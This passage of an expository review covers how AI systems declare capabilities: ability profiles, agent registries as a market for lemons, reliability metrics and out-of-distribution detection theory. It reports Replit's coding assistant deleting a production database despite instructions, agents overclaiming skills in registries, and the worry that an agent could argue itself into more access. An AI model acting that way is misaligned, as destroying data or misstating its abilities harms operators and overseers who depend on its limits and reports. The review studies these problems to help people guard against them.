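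More recent experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, have given mixed results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Models practised with three or four numbers. A small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles and about 40% of six-number ones when it had 32 tries at each. Models also learnt a family of arithmetic patterns that the researchers had removed from the practice set.

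In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, whether models learnt to combine skills depended on their earlier training. The models practised chains of three to five algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. Those that had already studied some two-part chains learnt to solve the longer ones, but those that had studied only the separate problems did not improve at all, even though they had every skill the chains required. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) likewise found that open models were usually poor at combining skills they had just been shown in a prompt, partly because they did not recognise that the task required combining them.

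These negative results rule out the simplest version of the combination argument, in which a model can do whatever its skills jointly allow. But they don't show that a list can bound what a model does. Two models with the same separate skills differed in whether they could chain them, so a reader with an accurate list of those skills still could not have told which chains either model would solve.

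### When a list is known to be complete

The main reply to the logical argument is that closed-world reasoning is sound when something else guarantees that the list is complete. Database researchers made such guarantees explicit. In 1989 Amihai Motro divided database integrity into validity (everything in the database is true) and completeness (the database contains everything that is true). For a capability list, validity is the floor, D ⊆ B, and completeness is the ceiling, B ⊆ D.

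A completeness statement may cover just part of a database. A hospital might vouch that its tables of admissions and prescriptions are complete, but not its table of allergies. A query for patients admitted in May who received penicillin then returns everyone who fits, while a query for patients admitted in May who are allergic to penicillin may miss some. In 1996, Alon Levy studied how to get complete answers from databases that are incomplete in this way.

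The same method works for capabilities. Let S be the kind of behaviour that a completeness statement covers, so that the statement is B ∩ S ⊆ D. Any behaviour in S that the system could produce would belong to B ∩ S and therefore to D, so the system cannot produce a behaviour in S that is not on the list. This is ordinary deduction, so if the system does produce one, the completeness statement was false, and whoever vouched for it made an identifiable mistake rather than just having a conclusion to revise.

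The reply succeeds against the claim that no list can bound a learned system. But the bound then depends entirely on the statement that the list is complete, and there are few ways to justify that statement for a trained network. The operator's decisions justify it for an enforced menu of tools, but not for the model's skills. The training text cannot justify it if models combine skills in ways that never appear in the text. Tests cannot easily justify it either, because a model may have a skill that the test failed to elicit.

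Trying every input would show everything a small enough system can do. A network that reads 20 on/off switches has 1,048,576 possible inputs, which a computer can run through in moments. But a prompt of ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possibilities, and real prompts are much longer. The alternative is to prove something about all inputs at once from the network's internal workings. For an ability such as forgery, that would require a precise definition of forgery and an account of every way the network's skills might combine to produce it.

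The sceptical view is therefore right in practice about the detailed abilities of an open-ended model. A list of those abilities sets a ceiling only if it is complete, and nobody currently has grounds to say that such a list is complete.

A declaration can still be complete in part. If an agent card has no entry for push notifications, for example, a client can conclude that the agent does not support them, but it cannot conclude from a missing skill that the agent lacks that skill. Publishers could make this difference explicit by marking each field they can vouch for as complete and leaving the skills field unmarked.

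## The view that declarations should state measured probabilities

A publisher who cannot guarantee that a list of skills is complete can still measure how well the system performs each listed skill. On the third view, a declaration should report those measurements. An entry would replace "can summarise contracts" with a statement of how often the summaries are correct, which contracts that figure covers, what evidence supports it, and when it expires.

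An entry that states a measured probability is easier to refute. "Can summarise contracts" is arguably true of a system that has done it once. A claim of 91% success on contracts under 20 pages is hard to defend if a buyer tries 200 such contracts and gets 140 good summaries.

But a success rate mainly makes the floor more precise. If 91% of summaries are correct, the other 9% are not, and readers can't tell from the figure whether those leave out a clause or invent one. To support a ceiling with a stated probability, testers have to define the behaviour that should not occur and count how often it does.

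### Ability profiles

A success rate describes the questions it was measured on. One DeepSeek model correctly answered 90.5% of questions on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a test of olympiad problems. A user can't predict much about a new question from either figure. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which places questions and models on the same scales so that a question can be compared with a model.

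The method first rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that does not need the ability, to "5+". As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(d − 1) can answer a question at level d, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. For example, a puzzle that states how each of five groups relates to the next, and asks what follows about the first and the last, might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds.

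The researchers wrote a scoring guide for each scale, and GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, or standard tests. Five of the researchers also rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with their consensus.

Next, the model under study answers the questions. For each scale, the researchers keep only questions on which no other demand is higher, and plot the model's success rate against the demand level. They then fit an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

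p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a))),

where p(d) is the chance of success at demand level d, k sets how steeply the curve falls, and a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. This halfway point is the model's ability on that scale. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should answer most level-3 questions correctly and fail most at level 5. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would cut its average score from 62% to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3.

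The 18 abilities together form an ability profile. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Zhou and colleagues illustrate its use with a system that has four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2. The system will probably fail a task that requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task requires level 4 in the second ability and the system has only level 2.

For numerical predictions, the researchers trained a separate program for each of 15 language models, using that model's record of successes and failures. The program takes a new question's 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the probability that the model will succeed. The table gives the chance that the program assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The averages give more weight to stronger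 models.

| Prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From demand ratings, average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| From demand ratings, GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| From demand ratings, OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| From question text, by a fine-tuned language model, average | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing by an average of one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the paper is 0.88 for GPT-4o, but it is for familiar tasks and measures how well the program ranks questions, not how many predictions are right.

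### Profiles for workplace tasks

An employer usually wants to know whether a model suits a job. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues adapted ADeLe to answer this question in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). Two language models rated test questions on 18 abilities used at work. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight groups. They then estimated the levels of six Google and OpenAI models in each group from the models' answers to 19,535 questions.

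Separately, 410 employees each picked the five activities that mattered most in their jobs. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five abilities they thought it needed most. Weighting the models' abilities by these points gave each model a suitability score for each of 18 activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on all of them. All six models were strong in language and factual knowledge, and weak at keeping track of objects and working out how to use them.

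These scores use employees' ratings of how important an ability is, not how much of it the work demands, so they are not probabilities of success. A receptionist and a tax lawyer might both rate factual knowledge as most important, but the lawyer needs far more of it. A score can therefore rank models for an activity even if none of them can do it. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide what to pilot. They profiled models without the tools and memory that a deployed agent would have.

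### Agents as a market for lemons

A measured probability is useful only if the publisher has a reason to report it honestly. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that today's agent protocols give no such reason. In Mittal's example, an agent reviewing a contract searches a registry for help with the indemnification clauses, which determine who compensates whom for losses. It finds another agent that lists this skill, but the fluent summary it gets back confuses the two parties. The second agent may not have intended to deceive, since language models often misjudge their own competence. But its registry entry looked just like that of an agent that gets such clauses right.

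The economist George Akerlof analysed this situation in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one, or "lemon", will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, so the average quality falls and the price falls further. In a market for agents, a provider who pays for a better model and careful testing earns no more than one who merely claims the same skill, and so has no reason to keep paying for them.

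Mittal proposes replacing the yes-or-no claim with a descriptor. For example, an agent's descriptor might list a reliability of about 0.91 for summarising indemnification clauses, along with the name, size and date of the benchmark used to measure it, and note that accuracy falls for texts longer than about 8,000 tokens. It would also include the version of the underlying model and expire after 30 days.

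The evidence matters most, because a provider can invent 0.91 as easily as it can tick a box. *AgentDID* (2026) proposes credentials that could carry such evidence. In its sample, an issuer signs an agent's score of 0.785 on a named version of a benchmark, with a link to the full report and a digital fingerprint of the test data. Providers can already sign agent cards, but *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that a signature establishes only who published a card and that nobody has altered it, so a correctly signed card can still contain false claims.

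Some designers reject numerical scores for decisions about permissions. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), the operator assigns each skill one of four fixed levels before the agent runs: unverified, declared, tested or formally proved. The paper rejects a continuous trust score because an agent could "argue itself into permission gradients", gaining a little more access each time. This is a good reason not to let a score directly control what an agent may do, but a caller choosing between two agents at the same level would still want to know which one is right more often.

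### When honest claims pay

Mittal models the incentives with two types of provider, reliable and unreliable. A provider earns B_H when callers believe it is reliable and B_L when they believe it is unreliable, so an unreliable provider gains g = B_H − B_L from a successful overclaim. If claims cost nothing and nobody checks them, every unreliable provider will make the same claim as the reliable ones, so the claim carries no information.

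Suppose that callers test providers, and that an unreliable provider must spend c in total to pass as reliable. It earns B_H − c by overclaiming and B_L by being honest, so it earns more by being honest when c > g. Reliable providers must also find it worthwhile to prove that they are reliable, so passing the tests must cost them no more than g.

For example, suppose a provider earns $100 if callers think it reliable and $60 if they don't, so g is $40. If faking the evidence costs $25, an unreliable provider makes $75 by overclaiming and will do so. If faking costs $55, it makes $45 by overclaiming and does better by telling the truth.

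Callers can raise c by sending tasks whose answers they already know, or by relying on an independent tester whose results others can reproduce. They can also remember which providers misled them. Mittal estimates that a provider caught overclaiming loses business worth roughly δ/(1 − δ) × p × g, where p is the chance of detection in each period and δ is how much the provider values the next period's income relative to this one's. With δ at 0.9 and p at 0.2, the loss is 1.8g, which is enough by itself to make honesty more profitable than overclaiming, but a provider that can return under a new name avoids this loss.

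Mittal's argument is analytical and includes no new measurements. In an accompanying simulation, providers switch from widespread overclaiming to honesty at c = g, but Mittal chose all their success rates and queried no language model, so the simulation illustrates the theory without testing it. Nobody yet knows how large c would be in a real network. Unreliable providers in the simulation are right 55% of the time. More than half of them would pass a single test question of typical difficulty, so callers would need longer tests than the one extra call per provider and task that Mittal gives as the worst case.

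### Errors along a chain

Stated probabilities, unlike yes-or-no claims, let a caller estimate how likely a chain of agents is to produce a correct result. In Mittal's example, one agent extracts the obligations from a contract, a second summarises the clauses, and a third resolves the cross-references. If each agent is right 85% of the time, independently of the others, and any error spoils the result, the final answer is right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

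Errors are unlikely to be independent, because many agents share training data and fail on the same inputs. If all three agents in the chain fail on the same contracts, the chain is right 85% of the time. If no two fail on the same contract, their 15% failure rates add up to 45%, and the chain is right 55% of the time. A cautious caller can plan on 55% without knowing how the errors are related.

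Checking each step makes the chain more reliable. If a check catches half of each agent's errors and someone corrects them, each step is right 92.5% of the time, and the whole chain is right about 79% of the time if errors are independent. All these figures assume the 85% holds for the inputs each agent actually receives. An agent tested on well-drafted contracts may do worse on a muddled extract from another agent.

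### Averages and worst cases

Two agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. Suppose each completes 90% of its tasks. One always fails on the same tenth of tasks, so an operator can learn to give those to a person. The other has a one in ten chance of failing on any task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a consistency score that distinguishes the two. The score is (2p̂ − 1)² averaged over all tasks, where p̂ is a task's success rate over repeated runs. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues applied this and 11 other measures to 15 models and found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy.

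Severity is harder to summarise. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from one, with a serious violation counting as 1 and a minor one as 0.25. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks, although few operators would regard them as equally safe. The researchers also report frequency and severity separately, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't offset a rare disaster. They advise treating any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

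Zhou and colleagues instead propose predicting whether the model will succeed on each question and declining those it will probably get wrong. This works for failures caused by difficulty, but it helps less when an agent does something destructive during an easy job, as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

Very low failure rates are also hard to establish by testing. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, testing alone could support that rate only after about three billion hours without such a failure. The rule also assumes that later inputs resemble the test inputs, which is false when an attacker searches for inputs that cause failure. Mittal concedes that a protocol can make answers checkable but can't guarantee them. An operator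 who can't accept even one deleted database therefore needs a check that blocks deletion, and can use measured probabilities to decide which of the permitted jobs to give the agent.

### Demands beyond the tests

A profile is least certain for the hardest tasks. ADeLe contains few good questions at level 5 or above, and the best models tested on it still answered a fair share of those correctly. Some of their ability scores are above 5 only because the researchers extended the fitted curve past the last data point.

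The workplace study has an even lower limit, since none of its 19,535 questions reached level 5 in any of the eight groups of abilities and only a small proportion reached level 4. Yet five of the six models scored around 6 for factual knowledge on a scale directly comparable with these levels. That figure depends on the assumed shape of the curve, because no question was hard enough to show where those models begin to fail. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model can fail a test that it would pass with the right prompt or tools.

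Zhou and colleagues reply that the scales have no upper end. They plan to add harder questions and a second scoring guide, which would divide everything now rated "5+" into levels from 5 to 10. Existing ratings would remain valid, and older models would fail most of the new questions. They attribute the weaker predictions on new benchmarks partly to combinations of demands missing from their 63 tasks. They expect that adding these combinations would make predictions as accurate as they are for familiar tasks, but have not yet shown this. Prunty and colleagues also blame the available tests, which are mostly text and include little long-term planning or tool use, and argue that the method can incorporate better tests as they appear.

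More questions would not fix every gap. Every ADeLe question has a correct answer, and the researchers discarded about 12% of a late version of the set because two automatic graders did not clearly agree on GPT-4o's answers. The resulting profile predicts whether a model will get something right when asked, but not whether it will add a false statement to a letter or send a file nobody requested. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for such tendencies, which would bring the method closer to measuring a ceiling.

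### Evidence after an update

A measured success rate describes the version that was tested. If a provider replaces the model behind an agent, the old rate may be too high or too low, even if the agent's name and list of skills stay the same. The expiry date in Mittal's descriptor limits a caller's reliance on old evidence to 30 days, but a provider could change the model on the second day. Mittal therefore treats the evidence as invalid as soon as the version changes, until somebody tests the agent again.

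Retesting with ADeLe takes fairly little work, because the demand ratings describe the questions and can be reused for each new model. The new model has to answer the questions, and then training the program that predicts its successes takes about four seconds on a laptop. Zhou and colleagues found that a smaller selection of questions gave nearly the same profiles.

The harder case is a provider that changes the model without changing the version number. The caller cannot see the model, so it can only keep sending tasks with known answers and watch for a decline. Small declines are difficult to spot. If an agent slips from 91% to 80%, it will get 16 out of 20 such tasks right on average, but an agent still at 91% will do that badly about one time in ten. Callers who pool their results would notice sooner, provided they send the agent similar tasks and it keeps the same identity.

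## Can a system tell that an input is outside its list? The theory

Users can infer little about how a system will handle a poem from its success rate on contracts. This would matter less if the system recognised that the poem was not a contract and declined it. Researchers call this open-set recognition, which means classifying inputs from known classes and rejecting the rest. A closely related task is detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source or class than the training data.

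Theorists have proved that detecting inputs outside a system's list is possible under some assumptions about those inputs and impossible under others. Which assumptions are true can't be determined from examples of the known classes.

### Why a classifier accepts strangers

A closed-set classifier assigns every input to the known class that fits it best, even if none fits well. Its confidence depends on how much better that class fits than the others. Developers therefore can't rely on low confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs, because an input can fit every class badly but still fit one much better than the rest.

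Suppose a program separates cats from dogs using one measurement, which averages 0 for cats and 2 for dogs. It scores each class as e^(−d²/2), where d is the input's distance from the class average, and divides each score by the sum of the two to get a probability. An average dog gets an 88% probability of being a dog. A lorry that measures 10 is far from both averages but further from the cats', so it gets a probability of more than 99.9999% of being a dog. If the program rejected every answer below 90%, it would reject the average dog and accept the lorry as a dog.

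*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) warns against this kind of threshold for the same reason. Some older classifiers can reject an input, but *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) points out that they still assume every input belongs to a known class, and reject an input when it's unclear which one.

Classifiers that divide inputs with a flat boundary have a similar weakness. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a program that learns to separate dogs from birds and frogs. The program labels everything on the dogs' side of the boundary a dog, including a raccoon that is far from any dog in the training data.

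### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues measure how much of the region a classifier accepts has no training examples nearby. They describe each input by d measurements, called features, so that it becomes a point in d-dimensional space. Open space, O, is the part of that space far from any known example. S is a large ball containing both O and the training examples, and f(x) is 1 if the classifier assigns x to the class of interest and 0 if it does not. The open space risk is

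R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

which is the share of the accepted region, by volume, that lies in open space.

For a flat boundary this share is close to 1. Suppose all the training examples lie within a distance r of some centre, the boundary passes through that centre, and S extends to a distance R from it. Then, with d features, a share 1 − (r/R)^d of the accepted region is further from the centre than any training example. With two features and R ten times r, this share is 99%. With ten features it is 99.9% even if R is only twice r.

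A classifier also has to get the known examples right. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the f that minimises

R_O(f) + λR_E(f),

where R_E is the error on the training examples and λ sets how much that error matters. For example, let classifier A have an open space risk of 0.9 and a training error of 2%, and let classifier B have 0.3 and 6%. With λ at 1, B is better, at 0.36 to A's 0.92. With λ at 20, A is better, at 1.3 to 1.5. The designer has to choose λ, although the best choice depends partly on how many unknown inputs the system will meet.

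Open space risk is a share of volume, not a probability of error. Scheirer and colleagues used volume because they had no reason to expect unknown inputs in one part of open space rather than another, but real unknown inputs may cluster. If a classifier's open space risk is only 1% but every raccoon falls in that 1%, the classifier will call every raccoon a dog.

Unknown inputs can also fall among the training examples, outside open space, as a wolf might among dogs. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, consider this overlap at least as big a problem for modern networks as open space. They also prove that a common feature-rescaling step in those networks keeps every input within a bounded region. Almost any method can then be said to have a bounded open space risk, so this property no longer separates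 good detectors from bad ones.

The 1-vs-set machine, proposed by Scheirer and colleagues in 2013, adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first and accepts only the slab between them. This excludes the raccoon. But Geng and Chen object in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition* (2018) that the slab still extends without limit in the other directions. Scheirer and colleagues had argued that a slab's share of a ball shrinks toward zero as the ball grows, so they counted its risk as zero. Their original ratio, however, compares open space with the accepted region, not with the whole ball. Nearly all of a long slab is far from the training examples, so by that ratio its risk is close to 1.

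### How open a problem is

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how far a task departs from a closed list:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)).

Training classes are those the system learns from, target classes are those it has to identify, and test classes are those it meets in testing. Suppose a system learns 10 classes, has to identify the same 10, and meets 40 in testing. The openness is then 1 − √(20/50), or about 0.37. It would be 0 if the system met only the 10 classes it had learnt, and about 0.86 if it met 1,000.

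The formula can give impossible values. Geng and colleagues give the example of a system that is trained on 10 classes, has to identify only three of them, and is tested on 15. Its openness is about −0.05, although five of the test classes were not in its training. They replace the number of target classes in the formula with the number of training classes, which gives 0.11 here and leaves the earlier example at 0.37.

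A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to know how many classes the system will meet. In a later method, Scheirer's group recommended setting a rejection threshold at half the openness. With 10 known classes, the threshold is 0.18 if the system will meet 40 classes in all and 0.43 if it will meet 1,000. Geng and Chen object that developers usually don't know the openness. Openness also ignores what the unknown classes look like. Thirty kinds of lorry count the same as thirty kinds of wolf and fox, although lorries are much easier to tell from dogs.

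### A threshold with no open space risk

Bendale and Boult proved that classifiers whose scores decline with distance from the training examples can reduce their open space risk to any chosen level, including zero. They define open space as everything more than a radius r from every training example. A high enough score threshold confines the accepted region to points within r of an example, so the region contains no open space. The result extends to weighted sums of such scores, and a second theorem extends it to linearly transformed features, such as projections onto fewer dimensions.

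Their own method, nearest non-outlier, scores each class in proportion to 1 − d/τ, where d is the input's distance from the class average and τ is a cut-off distance. It rejects an input if no class scores above zero. If τ is 3, the program that separates cats from dogs would reject the lorry, which is 8 from the dogs' average and 10 from the cats'. The scores don't have to sum to one, so they can all be low at once.

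The theorem shows only that a threshold with zero risk exists. Bendale and Boult warn that at that threshold "there may be minimal or no generalization ability", meaning that the classifier may reject new examples of the classes it was trained on. Suppose the training data contain dogs at 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3, and r is 0.1. The program can accept inputs from 1.7 to 2.1 and from 2.2 to 2.4 with no open space risk, but it must reject an ordinary dog at 2.15.

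If the designer sets r at 0.5, the program can accept that dog and still have zero open space risk, because the larger radius changes what counts as open space. Any unknown animal between 1.3 and 2.8 is then accepted without adding to the risk. In their experiments, Bendale and Boult chose τ by setting aside some classes and treating them as unknown, so the cut-off suits later unknowns only as far as they resemble those classes.

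### Learning from known inputs alone

Learning theorists study something closer to what users care about, which is how often a detector will be wrong. Let D_in be the distribution that produces known inputs and D_out the one that produces unknown inputs. The learner sees examples from D_in only. In use, a share α of inputs comes from D_out. A detector h can reject known inputs, at a rate R_in(h), or accept unknown ones, at a rate R_out(h). Its overall error rate is

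R(h) = (1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h).

If 10% of inputs are unknown, a detector that rejects 5% of the known inputs and accepts 30% of the unknown ones is wrong 7.5% of the time.

The learner knows which pairs of distributions are possible, but not which pair it faces. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend a paper they published in 2022. They call detection learnable if one algorithm works for every possible pair. As the number of examples grows, the algorithm's average error must approach the lowest that any permitted detector could achieve, at a rate that holds for all the pairs.

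Ordinary classification meets a standard like this for any distribution, provided that the set of permitted classifiers is not too rich. But an ordinary classifier learns from examples on both sides of the boundary, while a detector's training data come from only one side. The theorist Leslie Valiant raised this difficulty in 1984, when he observed that one can reasonably discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed but might prefer not to discuss those of "non-elephants" (quoted in Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026, *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*).

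### When known and unknown inputs overlap

Fang and colleagues proved that if known and unknown inputs can come from any pair of distributions, no algorithm can learn to detect the unknown ones, unless all the permitted detectors reject exactly the same inputs. The proof relies on pairs in which the same input could come from either distribution.

Suppose a detector should accept dogs and reject wolves, and that 10% of dog photographs and half of wolf photographs show an animal that could be either. If 1% of all photographs are of wolves, accepting the ambiguous ones causes errors on 0.5% of photographs, while rejecting them causes errors on 9.9%. If half of all photographs are of wolves, accepting causes errors on 25% and rejecting on only 5%. The better policy depends on how common wolves are, which cannot be estimated from dog photographs alone, however many there are.

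Knowing α would settle this particular case. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that some overlapping cases become learnable when α is known, because the learner only has to match the best achievable error, which need not be zero. But Fang and colleagues proved a similar impossibility for detectors that only rank inputs by how familiar they seem, where α plays no part. For example, the ranking that best separates dogs from wolves may separate dogs from foxes poorly.

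Many detectors reduce each input to a single score, which adds another limit. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends a 2021 theorem by Zhang and colleagues. If different inputs can have the same score, some other distribution produces exactly the same spread of scores as the known data. Suppose a detector scores animals by their distance from 2, the average for dogs, and known dogs lie equally on both sides of it. An unknown source that produces only animals above 2, at the same distances, will set off the detector exactly as often as dogs do. The theorem shows only that such a source could exist, so a system may never meet one.

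### When they do not overlap

If no input can come from both sources, a perfect detector exists, but a learner may still be unable to find it. Fang and colleagues proved that detection remains unlearnable under three fairly mild conditions on the permitted detectors. First, each input must be rejected by at least one detector. Second, there must be no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept. Third, the set of detectors must have a finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can divide in every possible way.

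Finite VC dimension makes ordinary classification learnable. But for standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues found that detection in the non-overlapping case is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures technically meet this condition, but even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7,398 possible versions.

Any finite set of examples fits many different boundaries. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. A million of them, scattered at random, are known, and another million, scattered among the first, are unknown. The learner sees 100 of the known numbers and is then given 0.3172, which could be on either list. If it accepts numbers it has not seen, it will accept all the unknown ones, and if it rejects them, it will reject nearly all the known ones. With enough examples it could memorise the known list, but that list could be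 any length, so no sample size chosen in advance is always enough.

Garov and Chaudhuri proved that the problem remains even if the learner can take any number of examples before stopping. For any rule it follows, some pair of non-overlapping distributions gives an expected error of at least α(1 − α). If 10% of inputs are unknown, that minimum is 9%. A detector that accepts everything has an error of 10%, so in the worst case learning can improve on that by at most one percentage point.

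They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the set of permitted detectors includes a perfect one and has a finite VC dimension. In their counterexample, each detector accepts every number from 0 to 1 except a single point. This set has a VC dimension of only 1, but detection is not learnable because each example rules out only one candidate for the excluded point, and infinitely many remain.

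### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri then looked for assumptions that would make detection possible, and distinguished two kinds of success. In uniform learning, a fixed number of examples, known in advance, is enough for every pair of distributions under consideration. In non-uniform learning, the learner reaches the required accuracy and stops, but the number of examples it needs depends on the pair and may have no upper limit across pairs. The table gives their main results. Every row assumes that known and unknown inputs do not overlap.

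| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Known and unknown inputs are more than a stated distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a stated maximum size |
| The density of known inputs, or of unknown ones, changes only gradually | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a stated maximum size |
| The known region is convex, with no dents or holes | No, with two or more features | No, with two or more features |
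| The known region is convex, and known inputs do not concentrate on its edge | Yes | No, with two or more features |

The minimum distance helps because if every unknown input is more than 1 away from every known one, any input within 1 of a training example must be known. A detector that accepts only those inputs never accepts an unknown one, and it rejects fewer known ones as examples fill the known region. If that region could be any size, nobody can say in advance how many examples will fill it. A maximum size limits the number, though the limit may be enormous. With one feature, five well-placed examples are enough to cover a region 10 units long, but with ten features, covering a cube with sides of 10 takes at least 3.9 billion.

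A gradually changing density has a similar effect. If the density of unknown inputs must fall gradually to zero before the known region begins, few unknown inputs will lie just outside that region.

Convexity means that everything between two known inputs is also known. With one feature, this is enough for a learner to work well. It accepts whatever lies between the lowest and highest examples, and after 99 examples it wrongly rejects 2% of known inputs on average. With two features, the same approach can fail badly. Suppose nearly all known inputs are spread around the rim of a circle. Joining the examples makes a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners, so the learner wrongly rejects nearly all other known inputs.

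Accepting only what must be known works for other shapes too. A designer can start with a family of regions that includes the true known region, and keep those that contain every example. The part they all share, called the closure, can't contain an unknown input. According to the established test, which Ben-David and colleagues describe, a fixed number of examples is enough for this approach exactly when the family has a finite VC dimension once every overlap of finitely many members is added to it. Intervals on a line meet this condition, but the family in which each region omits a single number doesn't, because the regions that fit a sample have only the sample itself in common.

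The new result by Ben-David and colleagues covers learners that must choose a region from the original family, as a developer must when the software supports only one type of boundary. This is harder because the closure may not belong to the family. For any sample, the learner then needs a limited list of regions that fit the sample, where each point outside the closure lies in only a small fraction of those regions. The learner picks one region from the list at random. For some families, no learner can succeed without a random choice.

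Fang and colleagues give a different condition for cases with only a finite number of possible known distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single detector can come close to both the best possible rate of accepting known inputs and the best possible rate of rejecting every kind of unknown input that might appear with them. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

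Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because real data often have helpful properties of this kind. That is plausible, but examples of known inputs can't confirm that the data in a new setting will have these properties. For example, a million photographs of dogs show how dogs vary, but not how closely a wolf might resemble one.

### Adding data from deployment

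Developers can sometimes collect unlabelled inputs from the place where the system will work. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, use such data to guarantee a detection rate. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the guarantee holds with a stated probability and margin of error.) Their example is a survey that identifies insects in freshwater samples. Scientists have a training set containing only the species they care about, and an unlabelled set that also contains other species, which the paper calls aliens.

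The method starts with any program that scores how unusual an input looks. Let F_0(x) be the share of clean examples that score x or less, F_m(x) the same share for the unlabelled mixture, and F_a(x) the share for aliens alone. If aliens make up a share α of the mixture, then F_m = (1 − α)F_0 + αF_a, and so

F_a(x) = (F_m(x) − (1 − α)F_0(x)) / α.

The scientists can therefore work out how aliens score without identifying any of them. Suppose aliens make up 10% of the mixture, and that 95% of clean examples and 86% of the mixture score 7 or less. Then F_a(7), the share of aliens that score 7 or less, is (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95) / 0.1, or 0.05. An alarm for every score above 7 will catch 95% of aliens, but it will also go off for 5% of the known insects.

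This method tolerates overlap between known and unknown inputs because it guarantees only the detection rate. A poor scoring program leads to more false alarms rather than a lower guaranteed rate. If the scores were pure noise, catching 95% of unknown inputs would require flagging about 95% of all inputs.

These shares come from finite samples, so Liu and colleagues calculate how many examples the guarantee requires. If the method aims to miss a share q of aliens, it will miss at most q + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when each of the two sets has more than

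n = ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

examples. To be 95% confident of catching at least 90% of aliens, with q and ε both at 0.05, the scientists need about 315,000 examples in each set if aliens make up 10% of the mixture, and about 35 million if they make up 1%. The formula is cautious, and in experiments a few thousand examples were often enough. But rare unknowns, which may be the ones that matter most, always demand far more data.

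The scientists need only an upper limit on α, not its exact value, provided that aliens do not tend to score as less unusual than known insects. A limit that is too high causes more false alarms. In the example, assuming 15% instead of the true 10% raises the estimate of F_a(7) from 5% to 35%, so the method lowers the threshold unnecessarily. Assuming too low a share is worse, because the method then underestimates how many aliens it misses, and the guarantee fails. Liu and colleagues had no way to derive a guaranteed limit from the data, so the scientists have to get one from their own knowledge or by inspecting a sample.

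The guarantee also assumes that later aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, and that the clean examples still represent the known inputs. Liu and colleagues say the first assumption makes the guarantee unsuitable against an adversary, who can switch to a new kind of input once the threshold is set.

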